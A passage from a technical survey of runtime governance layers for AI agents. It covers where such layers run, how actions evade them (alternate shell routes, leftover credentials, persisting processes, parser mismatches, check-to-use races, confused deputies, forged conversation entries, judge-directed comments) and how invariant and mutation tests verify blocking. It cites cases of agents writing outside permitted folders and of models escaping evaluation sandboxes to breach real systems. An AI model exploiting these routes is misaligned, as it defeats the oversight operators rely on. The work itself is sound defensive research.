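Tether's list includes Lean's compiler, but other compilers produced the kernel, the tracer and the rest of the layer's software. Most modern programs also include libraries that other people wrote and continue to update. Each update replaces code in the TCB, possibly with code that nobody at the company has examined. If an agent that writes software can merge changes into the project the company builds its governance layer from, it can alter the next version without attacking the current one.

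Administrators can deliberately stop the layer, replace its policy, copy its keys or give the agent a second route to the mail server. A company can require two people to approve such changes, but the software that enforces this requirement then becomes part of the TCB.

### Where the layer runs

A designer can remove some components from the TCB by moving the layer. Errico compares a layer inside the agent's own program, a gateway on the network, a monitor in the kernel and a hook in a vendor's service. Fatmi also describes a separate process on the same machine. The layer could also be placed in a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The table compares five of these placements for an agent that uses tools on other computers, with a layer inside the agent's process as the baseline.

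| Placement | What leaves the TCB | What enters the TCB | What the layer cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own process | Nothing | The agent's framework and every library in the process | Actions that don't call the layer's code |
| Separate process | The framework and its libraries | The channel between the processes and the permissions that keep them apart | The agent's conversation and memory, unless the framework passes them on |
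| Network gateway | The agent's machine | The gateway's machine and the network settings that force traffic through it | Local file changes and shell commands |
| Kernel | The framework, its libraries and local tools | The monitoring code and the people who can load or remove it | The purpose of an operation and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Hypervisor | The kernel of the agent's machine | The hypervisor, its virtual devices and the host computer | Individual files and programs inside the virtual machine |

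A layer inside the agent's process has the most information, because it can inspect the user's original request, the conversation and sometimes the model's written reasoning. However, Errico warns that a bug, a wrong setting or malicious code could let a tool call bypass the layer. Fatmi describes running in the same process as "a deployment optimization, not a semantic downgrade". This is true of the authorisation function, which returns the same verdict for the same inputs wherever it runs. But the trusted computing base still grows, because an agent that can run its own Python code in that process may be able to replace the function.

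Putting the layer in a separate process lets the kernel protect the layer's memory. This is of little use if the agent can still use the tools without going through the layer. The mail password, for example, has to move to files that the layer can read but the agent's user account can't.

A gateway receives tool calls over the network, checks them and forwards those it allows. Programs on the agent's machine can't bypass it if the network blocks all other traffic from that machine. Errico notes that a gateway misses shell commands and direct database connections, and that it doesn't receive the user's original request unless another program sends it. Errico recommends sending the request at the start of each session. But if the agent's framework sends it, a compromised framework could send a false one, so the gateway shouldn't relax a rule based on the request.

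Errico considers a monitor in the kernel the hardest to bypass. Ordinary programs need system calls to affect anything outside themselves, and the monitor can check each call. But the calls are low-level operations such as "connect to this address" and "write these bytes", which don't show that a sales report is being sent to a consultant. Errico concludes that a kernel monitor alone can't enforce rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session, and doesn't allow vendors that use only a kernel monitor to claim AARM compliance.

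Tether is partly a counterexample. It observes system calls and can still connect an upload to a copy that the agent made several commands earlier, although this requires the proxy and a lot of inference code. It can't determine what the user wanted. A governance layer can therefore use system calls to enforce rules about where data goes, but it needs other information to judge whether an action fits the user's request.

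A layer that records only the programs it knows has similar gaps. Sistla and colleagues describe this problem in Strands Box, an Amazon Web Services product that runs an agent's commands in isolation. Its built-in shell records which files a command reads and writes, but only for commands that the shell itself implements. Other permitted programs, such as the archiving tool tar, run separately without these records. After an agent has packed the inventory with tar, a rule can refer only to the text of the command.

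Kairos, the system that holds effects back before release, relies on a virtual machine. Even if the agent takes control of that machine's kernel, the hypervisor still controls its connections to the outside. At this level, however, a file change is only a change to some blocks on a virtual disk. A helper program inside the virtual machine could report which file changed, but an agent that controlled the kernel could falsify the report. (Some processors can protect a program even from the kernel and the hypervisor, which makes the guarantee depend more heavily on the processor's manufacturer.)

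A company that uses an agent on a vendor's computers may have none of these choices. It can supply a policy for the vendor's software to check before each tool call, but it has to rely on the vendor to check every time and wait for the decision. If the software starts the tool before the decision arrives, a rejection comes too late.

Placements can also be combined. Errico recommends a gateway or an in-process layer with a kernel monitor behind it. If both layers block connections to an address, a fault in only one will not let the connection through. This only helps with rules that both layers can enforce, and an administrator who can switch off both can still break the guarantee.

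### When a language model gives the verdict

Some harmful actions look ordinary from all of these positions. Suppose an agent has permission to edit a program and adds a subtle security flaw to it. The agent changes the right file with the right tool and sends nothing anywhere, so a fixed rule about files and destinations would not block the change. But a language model can read the change and may recognise the flaw.

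Sistla and colleagues estimated how common such cases are in two collections of recorded agent runs. They judged that a language model must inspect the content in 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest, which consists of system administration tasks, and 22.1% of runs in LinuxArena, which consists of software engineering tasks. They think no formal run-time monitor could handle these runs. Models can also interpret vague instructions. If a user asks an agent to "clean up my test data", a model can judge whether deleting a particular table is reasonable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already has an "Auto Mode" in which a model reviews actions before they run.

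When a judge model's "allow" is enough to release an action, the trusted computing base (TCB) includes that model, its prompt, the computers that run it and the code that interprets its answer. The reasons for keeping the agent's own model outside the TCB also apply to the judge. In particular, an attacker who controls the agent can put a message to the judge inside the proposed action, such as a comment that describes a malicious script as a routine backup.

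Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode could give different verdicts on the same recorded run. It also missed attacks inside scripts when the command line didn't show what the script would do. This was partly because it lacked information, since a fixed rule that received only the command line would miss the same attacks. A judge that received the script or a trace of its system calls might do better, but the varying verdicts would remain a problem.

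The meaning of the guarantee then depends on how the company words its policy. If the policy is "reject harmful changes", the decision assumption fails whenever the model misjudges a change. If the policy is "reject whatever the model rejects", the assumption holds as long as the surrounding code works, and the company can truthfully claim that no rejected action executes. That claim doesn't rule out harmful changes, because the model may have allowed them.

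A designer can keep the model out of the trusted computing base (TCB) for some rules by restricting what its verdict can do. In Errico's design, the layer rejects forbidden actions, such as deleting the production database, before it considers any context. For other actions, context can lead the layer to reject something the fixed rules allow, such as sending an outside email just after the agent has read customer records. It can also lead the layer to allow an action that the fixed rules would normally reject, because the action matches what the user asked for.

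One measure that Errico proposes for this match is semantic distance:

```
distance = 1 - cosine(embed(request), embed(action))
```

Here embed is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. When the directions are the same, the cosine is 1, so the distance is 0. Errico sets no universal threshold and leaves each company to find its own by experiment.

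If a company uses the embedding distance between an action and the request only to add rejections, a mistake by the embedding model may cause the layer to miss a suspicious email, but every fixed ban still holds. The model is therefore outside the trusted computing base (TCB) for those bans. If a short distance can override a ban, the model is inside the TCB for that ban, and an attacker has a reason to word a harmful action so that it resembles the request.

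A model can also be part of the TCB without deciding which actions to allow. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a trusted classifier could help Tether with attacks that depend on meaning. The classifier would predict which abstract actions a command performs, and the monitor would apply its fixed rules to those predictions. They note that the guarantees would hold only as far as the classifier is correct. If it labelled the security flaw as an ordinary edit, the monitor would follow its policy and allow the change.

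## How can an effect occur without an approved action?

A governance layer can return the right verdict every time and still fail to prevent an unapproved effect. The agent may reach a resource by a route the layer doesn't check (a failure of mediation), the layer may judge a description that differs from what runs (a failure of translation), or something may change after the verdict (a failure of binding). These failures usually come from a few design faults, and operating-system designers found remedies for most of those faults long before language models existed.

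### A second route to the same resource

A check on one tool leaves every other route to the same resource open, as in the earlier example of the mail tool and the shell.

In *Ring-0 by Default* (Ring 0 is the processor mode in which an operating system's kernel runs with full privileges), Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this fault in widely used coding agents, which now manage files, processes, network connections and stored state as an operating system does. They searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks. Only 11 had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as limits on memory use and activity records that the recorded program can't alter. Another 26 had counterparts whose protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that didn't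 cover every route. The remaining 14 had counterparts that worked so differently that the usual security reasoning no longer applied.

Most of these verdicts rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart. They tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to test whether the product would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model chose what to do, with five runs per setting. The researchers judged each result from the files and processes left on the machine, because a tool's own report might be wrong. The experiments confirmed 16 verdicts, made 7 more precise and changed 2 from "missing" to "present but weakly protected".

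The main finding was that the checks were in individual tools and did not cover the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in "bypass" mode, its most permissive setting, but the shell in all three products allowed them in that mode. When a real model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the file outside the folder in all five runs, including four in which the file tool had first blocked it. The built-in web-fetching tools also checked the destination, but the shell did not. In their stricter modes, Codex CLI confined the agent with a sandbox in the kernel and Claude Code asked a person for approval.

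The remedy is to put the check at a point that every route shares. For local files and network connections, that point is the operating system, which can apply one rule to a process and everything it starts. The office could run the agent under an account whose only permitted network connection is to the governance layer. The same restriction would then apply to any tool installed later. The layer would still need its detailed mail check, but the agent could no longer bypass that check.

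This works only if the isolation holds. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Isolation is therefore an assumption that people have to test in each deployment and again whenever the network changes.

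### A credential that works without the layer

Blocking network routes is less useful for a cloud service, which may accept a request from anywhere if it carries a valid key. Li and colleagues found that, under all three products, a process could read secrets such as access keys from another process belonging to the same user.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, move the restriction to the resource itself. Their broker is a program that makes changes to a company's cloud systems on behalf of agents, which hold no credentials for making such changes themselves. In their example, an agent wants to open one port in a firewall:

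1. The agent proposes the exact change, including the port and the range of addresses that may use it.
2. A separate admission service checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate. The certificate contains the approved change, an expiry time, the policy version and a number that works only once.
3. When the agent requests execution, the broker verifies the signature and compares the request with the certificate. It also checks that the certificate is still valid and that the firewall hasn't changed too much since the approval.
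4. The broker marks the single-use number as spent and obtains a temporary credential limited to this operation and this firewall.
5. The broker makes the change and signs a record of the outcome.

The agent could skip all five steps if it had another working key. The cloud platform must therefore refuse changes from every identity except the broker and the temporary sessions the broker creates. Then, if the agent finds a forgotten key to an ordinary service account, it can't use that key to change the firewall.

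The temporary credentials need limits too. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, they expire after 60 seconds. On Amazon's cloud they last at least 15 minutes, so a credential can outlast the change it was for. Amazon's permission rules can't always express a limit such as "only port 443". When they can't, the broker sends the request through its own proxy, which checks the port. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce a limit in the certificate, the broker rejects the request before creating a credential.

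The single-use number prevents a retry from carrying out one approval twice. If the broker crashes when the change may already have happened, it treats the number as used unless it can establish that nothing happened. The inconvenience is that the agent then has to apply for approval again.

He and Yu tested nine kinds of fault, such as reused certificates and altered requests, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker blocked them all. But they wrote both the system and the tests, and the broker's own components rejected the request in every scenario, so the results are weak evidence about requests that never reach the broker. Their theorem assumes that the platform rejects such requests, and it leaves out the emergency accounts that human administrators keep. A company that adopts this design needs to try its other credentials directly against the platform and confirm that each one fails.

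### Processes that outlive the check

A command can start a program that keeps running after the command finishes. If the layer checks only proposals, it approves the command but doesn't check what the program does afterward, which may include writing files for hours. A scheduled task has the same problem, except that the program starts later.

An agent's tools may fail to stop such a program. In all five runs of one experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's stop function reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and the identifiers it gave belonged to a wrapper around the process. Codex CLI stopped the right process each time. A false report of success may lead a person or a governance layer to rule out further effects.

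One remedy is to put each command and all its descendants in a group that the operating system can end as a unit. The layer should then check the operating system's list to confirm that no process in the group remains. Tether's tracing stops with the main command, but Sistla and colleagues suggest extending it to the whole container, the isolated environment in which the commands run. A background process could then keep working while the layer still checked what it does.

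Schedules need a different rule because the process doesn't exist yet when the layer approves them. The layer can treat each scheduled run as a new action and check it against the policy in force at that time. Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task in Claude Code persisted when an interrupted session resumed, although it didn't run during their test. They recommend asking for approval of schedules again when a session resumes.

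### One request, two readings

The governance layer missed the hidden recipient in the earlier mail example because the layer and the mail tool parsed the same text by different rules. Making the layer's parser more careful helps only until an update changes how the mail tool parses text.

A safer design has only one program interpret the text. The layer parses the request into fields and checks them, and the mail tool receives only those fields. If the tool takes recipients only from the recipient field, a line break in the subject can't add one. The tool must also keep the fields separate when it passes the message to the mail server, or the server can interpret the message differently from the layer.

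Shared parsing doesn't help when a command's text doesn't determine its effect, as when it runs a script by name. Tether handles many such commands by translating system calls into abstract actions, but some channels have no translation yet. When a program uses a database, Tether can detect the connection but can't follow individual pieces of data through the tables, so an agent might store a secret there and later read it back without its "Secret" label.

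The safe response is to deny channels by default, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The layer permits only the channels whose effects it can interpret, and refuses the rest or asks a person to decide. The designer can permit another channel once someone writes a reliable translation for it.

Sistla and colleagues did part of this in a restrictive version of their policy. It blocks connections to database services such as PostgreSQL and MySQL, access to the files where databases keep their data, and attempts to start background processes. But the policy allows anything its rules don't forbid, so a kind of database they don't cover might pass as ordinary file or network activity. A strict default-deny policy would block it, but would also stop many harmless programs until somebody had examined how they communicate.

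### A change between check and use

An action can also acquire a new meaning after the layer has approved it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that operate a web browser:

```
s_c ≠ s_u   and   Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent checks it, and s_u is its state when the action takes place. Bind(a, s) is what action a refers to in state s. The fault occurs when the page changes so that the same action refers to something else. In one of the paper's examples, an agent decides to click on a news site's homepage, an advertisement loads over that spot, and the click opens the advertisement. A price can also change while the "buy" button stays where it was.

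The gap is long because the model may need several seconds to choose its next step. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found the fault widespread. In their study the agent did the checking, but a governance layer that approves "click at this position" has the same weakness.

If the request itself might change, the program that receives it can capture it once. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) describes this for online shops that sell to AI agents. A shop's systems exchange records that state whether an agent may, for example, complete a purchase. The receiving program makes one copy of the record as plain data and freezes the copy so that nothing can alter it. It then checks the copy's signature and expiry time, and confirms that the copy matches the agent and the purchase in question. From then on, it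 uses only the copy.

To test this step, Sfiris built a record that returned "blocked" the first time a program read it and "allowed" the second time. A version without the frozen copy checked the record, read it again and treated the purchase as allowed. The version with the copy read the original only once and kept the purchase blocked. A governance layer can likewise judge a frozen copy of an agent's request and pass that same copy to the tool. In the office example, the copy has to contain the whole text of the saved draft, because if it contained only the file name, the agent could still edit the draft after the check.

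The price or stock can change after an order is frozen, so Sfiris adds a comparison just before the purchase. The record includes hashes (short fingerprints) of the facts behind the decision, and the program compares them with the current facts. In each of seven scenarios where a relevant fact had changed, such as the price or the buyer's spending limit, the comparison stopped the earlier approval from being used. Without it, a purchase approved at the old price went ahead. The scenarios were invented, and Sfiris wrote the rules and expected results as well as the software, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how it would perform in a real shop.

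Jiang and colleagues propose checking the page for changes immediately before the action, which shortens the gap between check and action from seconds to around a tenth of a second but doesn't close it. The broker's comparison of the firewall with its earlier state can also miss a recent change, because cloud platforms sometimes report out-of-date information. If the comparison is strict, it can reject requests over minor changes, such as an edited description. When He and Yu allowed no difference at all, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload.

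The gap closes completely only if the resource performs the check and the action as a single operation. A database can do this with an instruction such as "reduce the stock by one if any is left". A program can open a file first and then check the open file, so that nobody can substitute another under the same name. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers offer no equivalent, because an outside program can't pause a page while deciding what to do.

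*Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents' tools. A language model first labels pairs of tool calls where a change between the two could be dangerous. When the agent is about to make such a pair, the system replaces both calls with one combined tool, so the agent no longer spends time reasoning between them. Together with reworded prompts and a monitor that halts risky sequences, this reduced the share of runs with such a fault from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). That review found only two papers on the problem in agents.

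Models often avoid overwriting someone else's change even when the editing tool would allow it. Li and colleagues changed a file while an agent was working on it. Of the products' editing tools, only Claude Code's rejected a write based on an outdated version of the file. Yet the other person's change survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model, because the model reread the file or only added to it. This is reassuring for everyday work, but a model that skipped the rereading would overwrite the change.

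### A trusted tool acting on an untrusted request

Suppose the office has a reporting tool that can read the whole finance drive, while the agent's account can read only the sales folder. The policy permits the agent to use the tool, so if the agent asks it to summarise the salary file, the layer approves the call and the tool reads the file with its own permissions. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

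The layer's description of the action was too coarse, since "use the reporting tool" covers files that the agent may not read. The layer could also check the file name, but it would have to recognize every way of referring to a file that the tool accepts. A better remedy is for the tool to use the requester's permissions. One way to do this is with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and grant access to it. The agent can pass the tool only the tokens it holds, and it has none for the salary file.

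An agent can be a confused deputy too. If it follows instructions in a stranger's email and forwards the sales figures, it uses the employee's authority for the stranger. Some designs have a sub-agent read untrusted text, but this limits the damage only if the sub-agent has fewer permissions than the agent that started it. In all 45 runs of an experiment by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if the agent that started it could. The software that starts a sub-agent should therefore remove every permission the sub-agent's task doesn't need.

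The software around the model can make the same mistake with stored text. When a session resumed, all three products accepted a correctly formatted forged entry in the saved conversation as a message from the user. A governance layer that relaxes a rule at the user's request could then be relying on text the agent wrote. To prevent this, the company can store the conversation where the agent can't write to it and have the software verify each entry's origin before loading it.

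Tools also have ordinary bugs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that provide tools to agents, which found conventional security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. The study also found "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains instructions aimed at the model, in 5.5%, though the two groups may overlap. A layer that approves calls by tool name can't detect either problem. Giving each tool only the permissions it needs limits what a faulty tool can do with an approved request.

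## What do invariant tests show?

A test can examine only some of the states that an invariant covers. To test an invariant, a tester puts the system into a chosen state, attempts an action that would break the invariant, and checks the outcome. For the office's rule that no outside address may appear in the record of delivered mail, the tester starts with an empty record, proposes sending the message to the consultant, and reads the record on the mail server.

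Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, ran tests of this kind on Touba, a programming language for agents. Touba's runtime checks each action against permissions declared in the program, so it works as a governance layer. In their example, a coordinating agent can delegate work to a specialist agent, and only the specialist may call the tool that writes an invoice number to a register. Each test starts with an empty register. A script supplies the agents' proposals, so the test doesn't have to wait for a real model to propose something forbidden. Each forbidden proposal has a permitted control that differs in one respect:

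| Forbidden proposal | Outcome | Change in the control | Outcome of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator calls the tool directly | Tool never starts; register empty | The coordinator delegates to the specialist | One entry |
| A person approves a write, but the tool lacks write permission | Tool never starts; register empty | The tool has write permission | One entry |
| The specialist makes a second call when the limit is one | Only the first call's entry | The limit is two | Two entries |

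In the controls, the same set-up produces an entry when the action is permitted. Without them, an empty register would be weak evidence of blocking, because the tool might be broken or the tester might be reading the wrong file.

Ordinary use would not have tested any of this. Lo and colleagues also ran 1,225 business tasks with real models, 490 of them on Touba, and in the Touba records the runtime never refused an action for lack of permission. Those runs measured whether the agents finished their tasks, and the permission checks had nothing to block.

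### Checking the effect

A "deny" message shows only that the layer rejected the action. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a support agent that asks a separate service whether it may send an email. The service returns its decision to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". After a denial, the agent could still send the email unless another control stopped it, and a test that looked only for the word "deny" would pass.

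A test of blocking therefore has to establish that the forbidden effect is absent without relying on the layer's own reply. Lo and colleagues met this observed-effect criterion by counting how often the tool's code started and by reading the register separately. The count reveals a tool that started and then failed, and the register reveals an entry that arrived by another route.

Replies and effects can differ a good deal. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested a program that checks agents' tool calls and passes them to outside suppliers. Scripts replaced the agents, the suppliers were simulations, and a separate ledger recorded every effect. In 60 runs, they killed the program partway through a request, restarted it and tried again. All 60 runs eventually reported success, but in 25 of them the action had happened twice. (They chose conditions likely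 to cause duplicates, so this is not a failure rate for normal use.)

An error message can be just as misleading. When a supplier acted but its reply was lost, the program could report only that the outcome was unknown, even though the ledger recorded an effect. A tester who took every error as proof that nothing happened would have counted this case as a successful block.

The observation also has to last long enough. If a retry routine sends a rejected message ten minutes later, a test that reads the mail record immediately will wrongly pass. The tester can catch this by triggering retries, restarts and scheduled tasks before reading the record.

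### PunkGo

PunkGo illustrates why the observed-effect criterion matters. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents it as a way to give people a complete, tamper-evident record of what agents did on their own computers. Zhang calls its central component a kernel, although it runs as an ordinary program. This component checks each submission against the agent's permissions and adds accepted submissions to a log.

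Zhang assumes that the kernel's code is correct, that the hardware works, and that nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, but does not trust the agent. The guarantees apply only to a Level 1 adversary, which is an agent without special privileges that can only send requests to the kernel. They do not cover a Level 2 adversary, which has administrator access and can stop the kernel, edit the stored log and recompute its hashes.

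The log is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash, the root, changes if any entry changes. Anyone who has kept the root can use it to check that an entry is still in the log. Each agent also has a budget of "energy", which its actions use up. Zhang states five invariants and tests each one:

| Invariant | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only: existing entries never change | Submit 5 actions, then edit the third entry directly in the database | The edited entry no longer matched the original root |
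| Completeness: every permitted action within budget gets an entry | Submit 20 actions, 5 of them outside the agent's permissions | 15 recorded; 5 rejected, with no entry |
| Integrity: the root always matches the log | Check 10 entries with a separate verifier, then add 5 more | All 10 passed, and the longer log was a valid extension of the shorter one |
| Boundary enforcement: no action outside an agent's permissions enters the log | Try 7 permitted and forbidden cases, built around an agent limited to one folder | All 7 as expected |
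| Energy conservation: no balance falls below zero | Spend a budget of 100 at 15 per action | 6 actions accepted; the seventh rejected with 10 left |

The integrity test is well designed because its verifier shares no code with the kernel, so a mistake in the kernel's hashing would probably show up. The append-only test checks detection rather than prevention, since the edit did change the stored entry. Making that edit required the database access of a Level 2 adversary, who could also have recomputed the whole tree. The completeness test covered three of PunkGo's four action types and left out "execute", the type used for running commands.

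The main limitation is that the kernel doesn't carry out actions. Zhang calls it "a *committer*, not an executor". An agent changes a file and then submits a description of the change, or runs a command and then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks the format of these submissions but not whether they are true.

The five rejections in the completeness test therefore show that the kernel kept five entries out of its log. If an agent had changed five forbidden files before submitting, the files would have stayed changed, and the log wouldn't mention them because the kernel doesn't record rejected submissions. An agent that submits nothing leaves no trace in the log. PunkGo can also hold a submission until a person approves it, but a truthful submission for a command includes its exit code, so the command has already run before the hold begins.

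PunkGo is therefore a log that checks permissions before accepting entries, and none of the five tests shows that it blocks an effect. Zhang acknowledges that the kernel records what agents claim and leaves containment to the software that runs them. Possible extensions include a sandbox for that software and a comparison of the agents' claims with the computer's system calls.

Zhang also describes PunkGo as having a "verified kernel", which overstates the evidence. The arguments for the five invariants are proof sketches about an abstract description of the kernel, and Zhang leaves machine-checked verification of the code to future work. The paper's first assumption is that this code is correct. The evidence supports only the claim that the kernel behaved as specified in a small number of test cases.

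When a person approves a held action, the kernel resubmits it with a marker that switches off the approval check. None of the tests Zhang describes covers an agent submitting an action with that marker already in place, though the kernel may well handle this correctly.

### Generated inputs

Testers can cover more cases with property-based testing, in which they write down a property that should hold for every input and a program generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the office, the property might be that no message with an outside recipient reaches the mail server's record. The program could then try thousands of messages with unusual capitals, several recipients or line breaks in the subject. When a message breaks the property, many tools automatically simplify it to the part that causes the failure, such as a subject with one line break and a hidden recipient.

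The program can also generate sequences of events, such as a proposal, a change to the list of domains, a crash and a restart. After each event, the test compares the real mail record with what the step function predicts. This can find faults that appear only after an unusual combination of ordinary events, which people rarely think to write tests for.

The results depend heavily on how the program chooses its inputs. The faulty filter that accepts any address ending in the company's domain name would probably pass a test with a million random addresses, because hardly any of them would end in the right letters. A tester who suspects this kind of mistake can tell the program to produce near matches. If every generated case passes, the tester needs a statistical argument, based on how the cases were chosen, to judge how much confidence that justifies.

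### Deliberate faults

If a suite of tests never fails, the layer may work, or the tests may be unable to detect its faults. Mutation testing helps to tell which. The tester makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a mutant, the suite misses that fault.

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tried this on the part of a chat program for agents that rebuilds a conversation from events that may arrive twice or out of order. All 11 of their tests passed on the correct version, and 8 failed on a version with every defect Xu and Tao had in mind. But all 11 tests also passed on a version that lacked only the check for repeated event identifiers.

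The program had two guards against repeated events. The second rejected old sequence numbers, which hid the absence of the first. A governance layer can have the same problem. If the mail tool also refuses outside addresses, a test of the whole system will pass even when the layer approves everything. The tester has to switch off each check in turn to find out whether the other works.

Xu and Tao added a test for this fault and froze the suite. They then asked someone who hadn't seen the contents of the tests to specify ten more mutants, and the suite caught five. Three of the others survived because no test used an input for which the fault made a difference. One of these ignored capitalization when comparing session identifiers, and no test used two identifiers that differed only in capitalization. Stricter checks on the results would not have caught these three. The remaining two corrupted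 the program's internal state without changing the output the tests examined.

With five new inputs and no change to how the tests judged results, the suite caught all the surviving mutants. Xu and Tao don't claim that the improved suite would do as well on ten new mutants. The earlier result of five out of ten also doesn't estimate how many ordinary programming mistakes the suite would catch, because whoever specified the mutants was trying to get past the tests.

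Mutants also show how many tests check blocking. Waghmare and Sufi ran 43 tests on five faulty versions of their program and caught all five. One version executed calls that the policy had denied, and only 4 of the 43 tests failed on it. The other 39 would have passed whether or not the program enforced its denials, so the size of a test suite is a poor measure of how well it tests blocking.

It also matters why the system rejects a mutant. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes mutants for each of the design's trusted premises, including mediation and the link between what the system approves and what it commits, and gives the reason the system should reject each one. Mutants that only corrupt a record's outer hash don't count, presumably because a simple integrity check would reject them before the check being tested ran.

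### Every state of a small model

A program can check every state of a simple enough system. Real governance layers are too large for this, so testers build a small model that keeps only the parts relevant to the invariant. A program starts from the model's initial state, applies every possible step, and repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. If it tries shorter paths before longer ones, the first violation it finds comes with the shortest sequence of steps that leads to it.

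*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this method to Antahkarana, a system for running agents that can change some of their own rules. In Antahkarana, an action can execute only with a single-use token, which the system issues after an "allow" verdict for that action. Soni checked three invariants in all 291 reachable states of the model of this core: nothing executes without a valid token, no token works twice, and an agent does nothing after a supervisor stops it.

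Soni also requires every search to come with deliberately broken models that it must catch. The search found a way around the token check in 4 steps, a reused token in 5, and an action after a stop in 8. Developers can replay such a path and see exactly what went wrong. Later releases added further groups of invariants:

| Group of invariants | What the checker covered | Broken models caught |
|---|---|---|
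| Core rules for actions | 291 states | 3 |
| Memory | 273 states | 4 |
| Agent's tool use and budget | 273 states | 5 |
| Abstention and signed records | Sampled inputs | 6 |
| Many agents running together | 148 states | 15 |
| Self-improvement | 72 combinations of inputs | 5 |
| Where outputs may go | 8 scenarios | 2 |

The group on abstention and signed records uses property tests because its invariants concern probabilities and signatures, which don't form a small set of states.

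Soni reports that the core invariants held through six further releases. This is limited evidence about the system's code, because the search runs only on the model. If the model stays the same between releases, the search gives the same result however the code changes. To check the system against the model, Soni replays records of the system's behaviour through the model, and a release fails if the model rejects any of them. The model accepted a million artificial records of legal behaviour and rejected one that Soni had written to contain a bypass. However, an effect that took an unrecorded route would not appear in the records.

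Lo and colleagues searched a small model of Touba's permission checks. Each of eight checks could pass or fail, human approval could be required or not, and the limits on model calls and tool calls could each be 0, 1 or 2:

```
2^8 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 configurations
```

The search covered 203,712 states across these configurations and found no violation. It also detected all ten weakened versions of the model, each missing one condition.

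The simplifications that make such a search possible also limit what it can find. In this model, a permission check is just a value that is true or false. The search can establish that the layer acts correctly on the results of its checks, but not that the code computes those results correctly. The check and the start of the action are also a single step, so nothing can change between them, and time-of-check faults can't occur in the model at all. Each configuration allows at most two operations, so a fault that needs a third would remain hidden. (Formal proofs can cover runs of any length.)

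### Which faults the tests find

Invariant tests are especially good at catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. Once written, a test takes almost no effort to run again. Antahkarana's full set of tests, which grew from 122 to 563, runs on every change.

Invariant tests are also good at finding wiring faults, where each part works but somebody has connected the parts wrongly. Suppose a programmer adds a second mail tool and forgets to route it through the governance layer. A test that tries a forbidden recipient with every installed tool will find the message in the mail server's record, but a test that calls the layer's checking function directly will miss the fault, because that function still returns "reject".

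The hardest faults to find are in assumptions that the tests share with the system. Many tests assume mediation because they submit every proposal through the layer's normal entry point. To test mediation, the tester has to start with the agent's account, files and network access, and try to reach the mail server by any route. Li and colleagues came close to this in their scripted experiments on coding agents.

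The tests may also share the layer's rules. *Mind the GAP*, a 2026 paper on whether models' safety in text carries over to tool calls, uses one set of written contracts both to block forbidden calls and to score whether a call was safe. (It is unrelated to the similarly titled paper on time-of-check faults.) The scores are consistent, but if a contract omits a dangerous call, the layer allows the call and the test scores it as safe. Shared code causes the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi found that their program and a second version agreed on every fault they tested, but noted that both used the same permission checks, so the agreement was not independent confirmation.

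Testers can reduce this dependence by using components separate from the layer's own. If the test uses the layer's parser to read the recipients of a message, both will miss a recipient hidden in the subject line, but the mail server's delivery record will include it. No component can help with a route that nobody has thought of. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a validator that checks an inventory of the routes by which an agent can cause effects. The validator rejected all 24 deliberately faulty versions, including five with an added route around the checks. But those routes were in the data it examined. Somebody still has to compare the inventory with the real installation to find any missing routes.

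## What do adversarial tests show?

In an adversarial test, a person or program searches for a case that fails, whereas invariant tests such as PunkGo's check cases chosen in advance. The searcher has a goal, such as getting a secret file off the machine, and can often use the result of one attempt to choose the next. One working bypass is enough to refute the guarantee. If the search finds nothing, the layer may be sound, or the searcher may have been weak, short of time or looking in the wrong place.

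Tether's developers tested it with randomly generated commands, recordings of earlier attacks, and a live agent that tried to get past it.

### Random commands with a known answer

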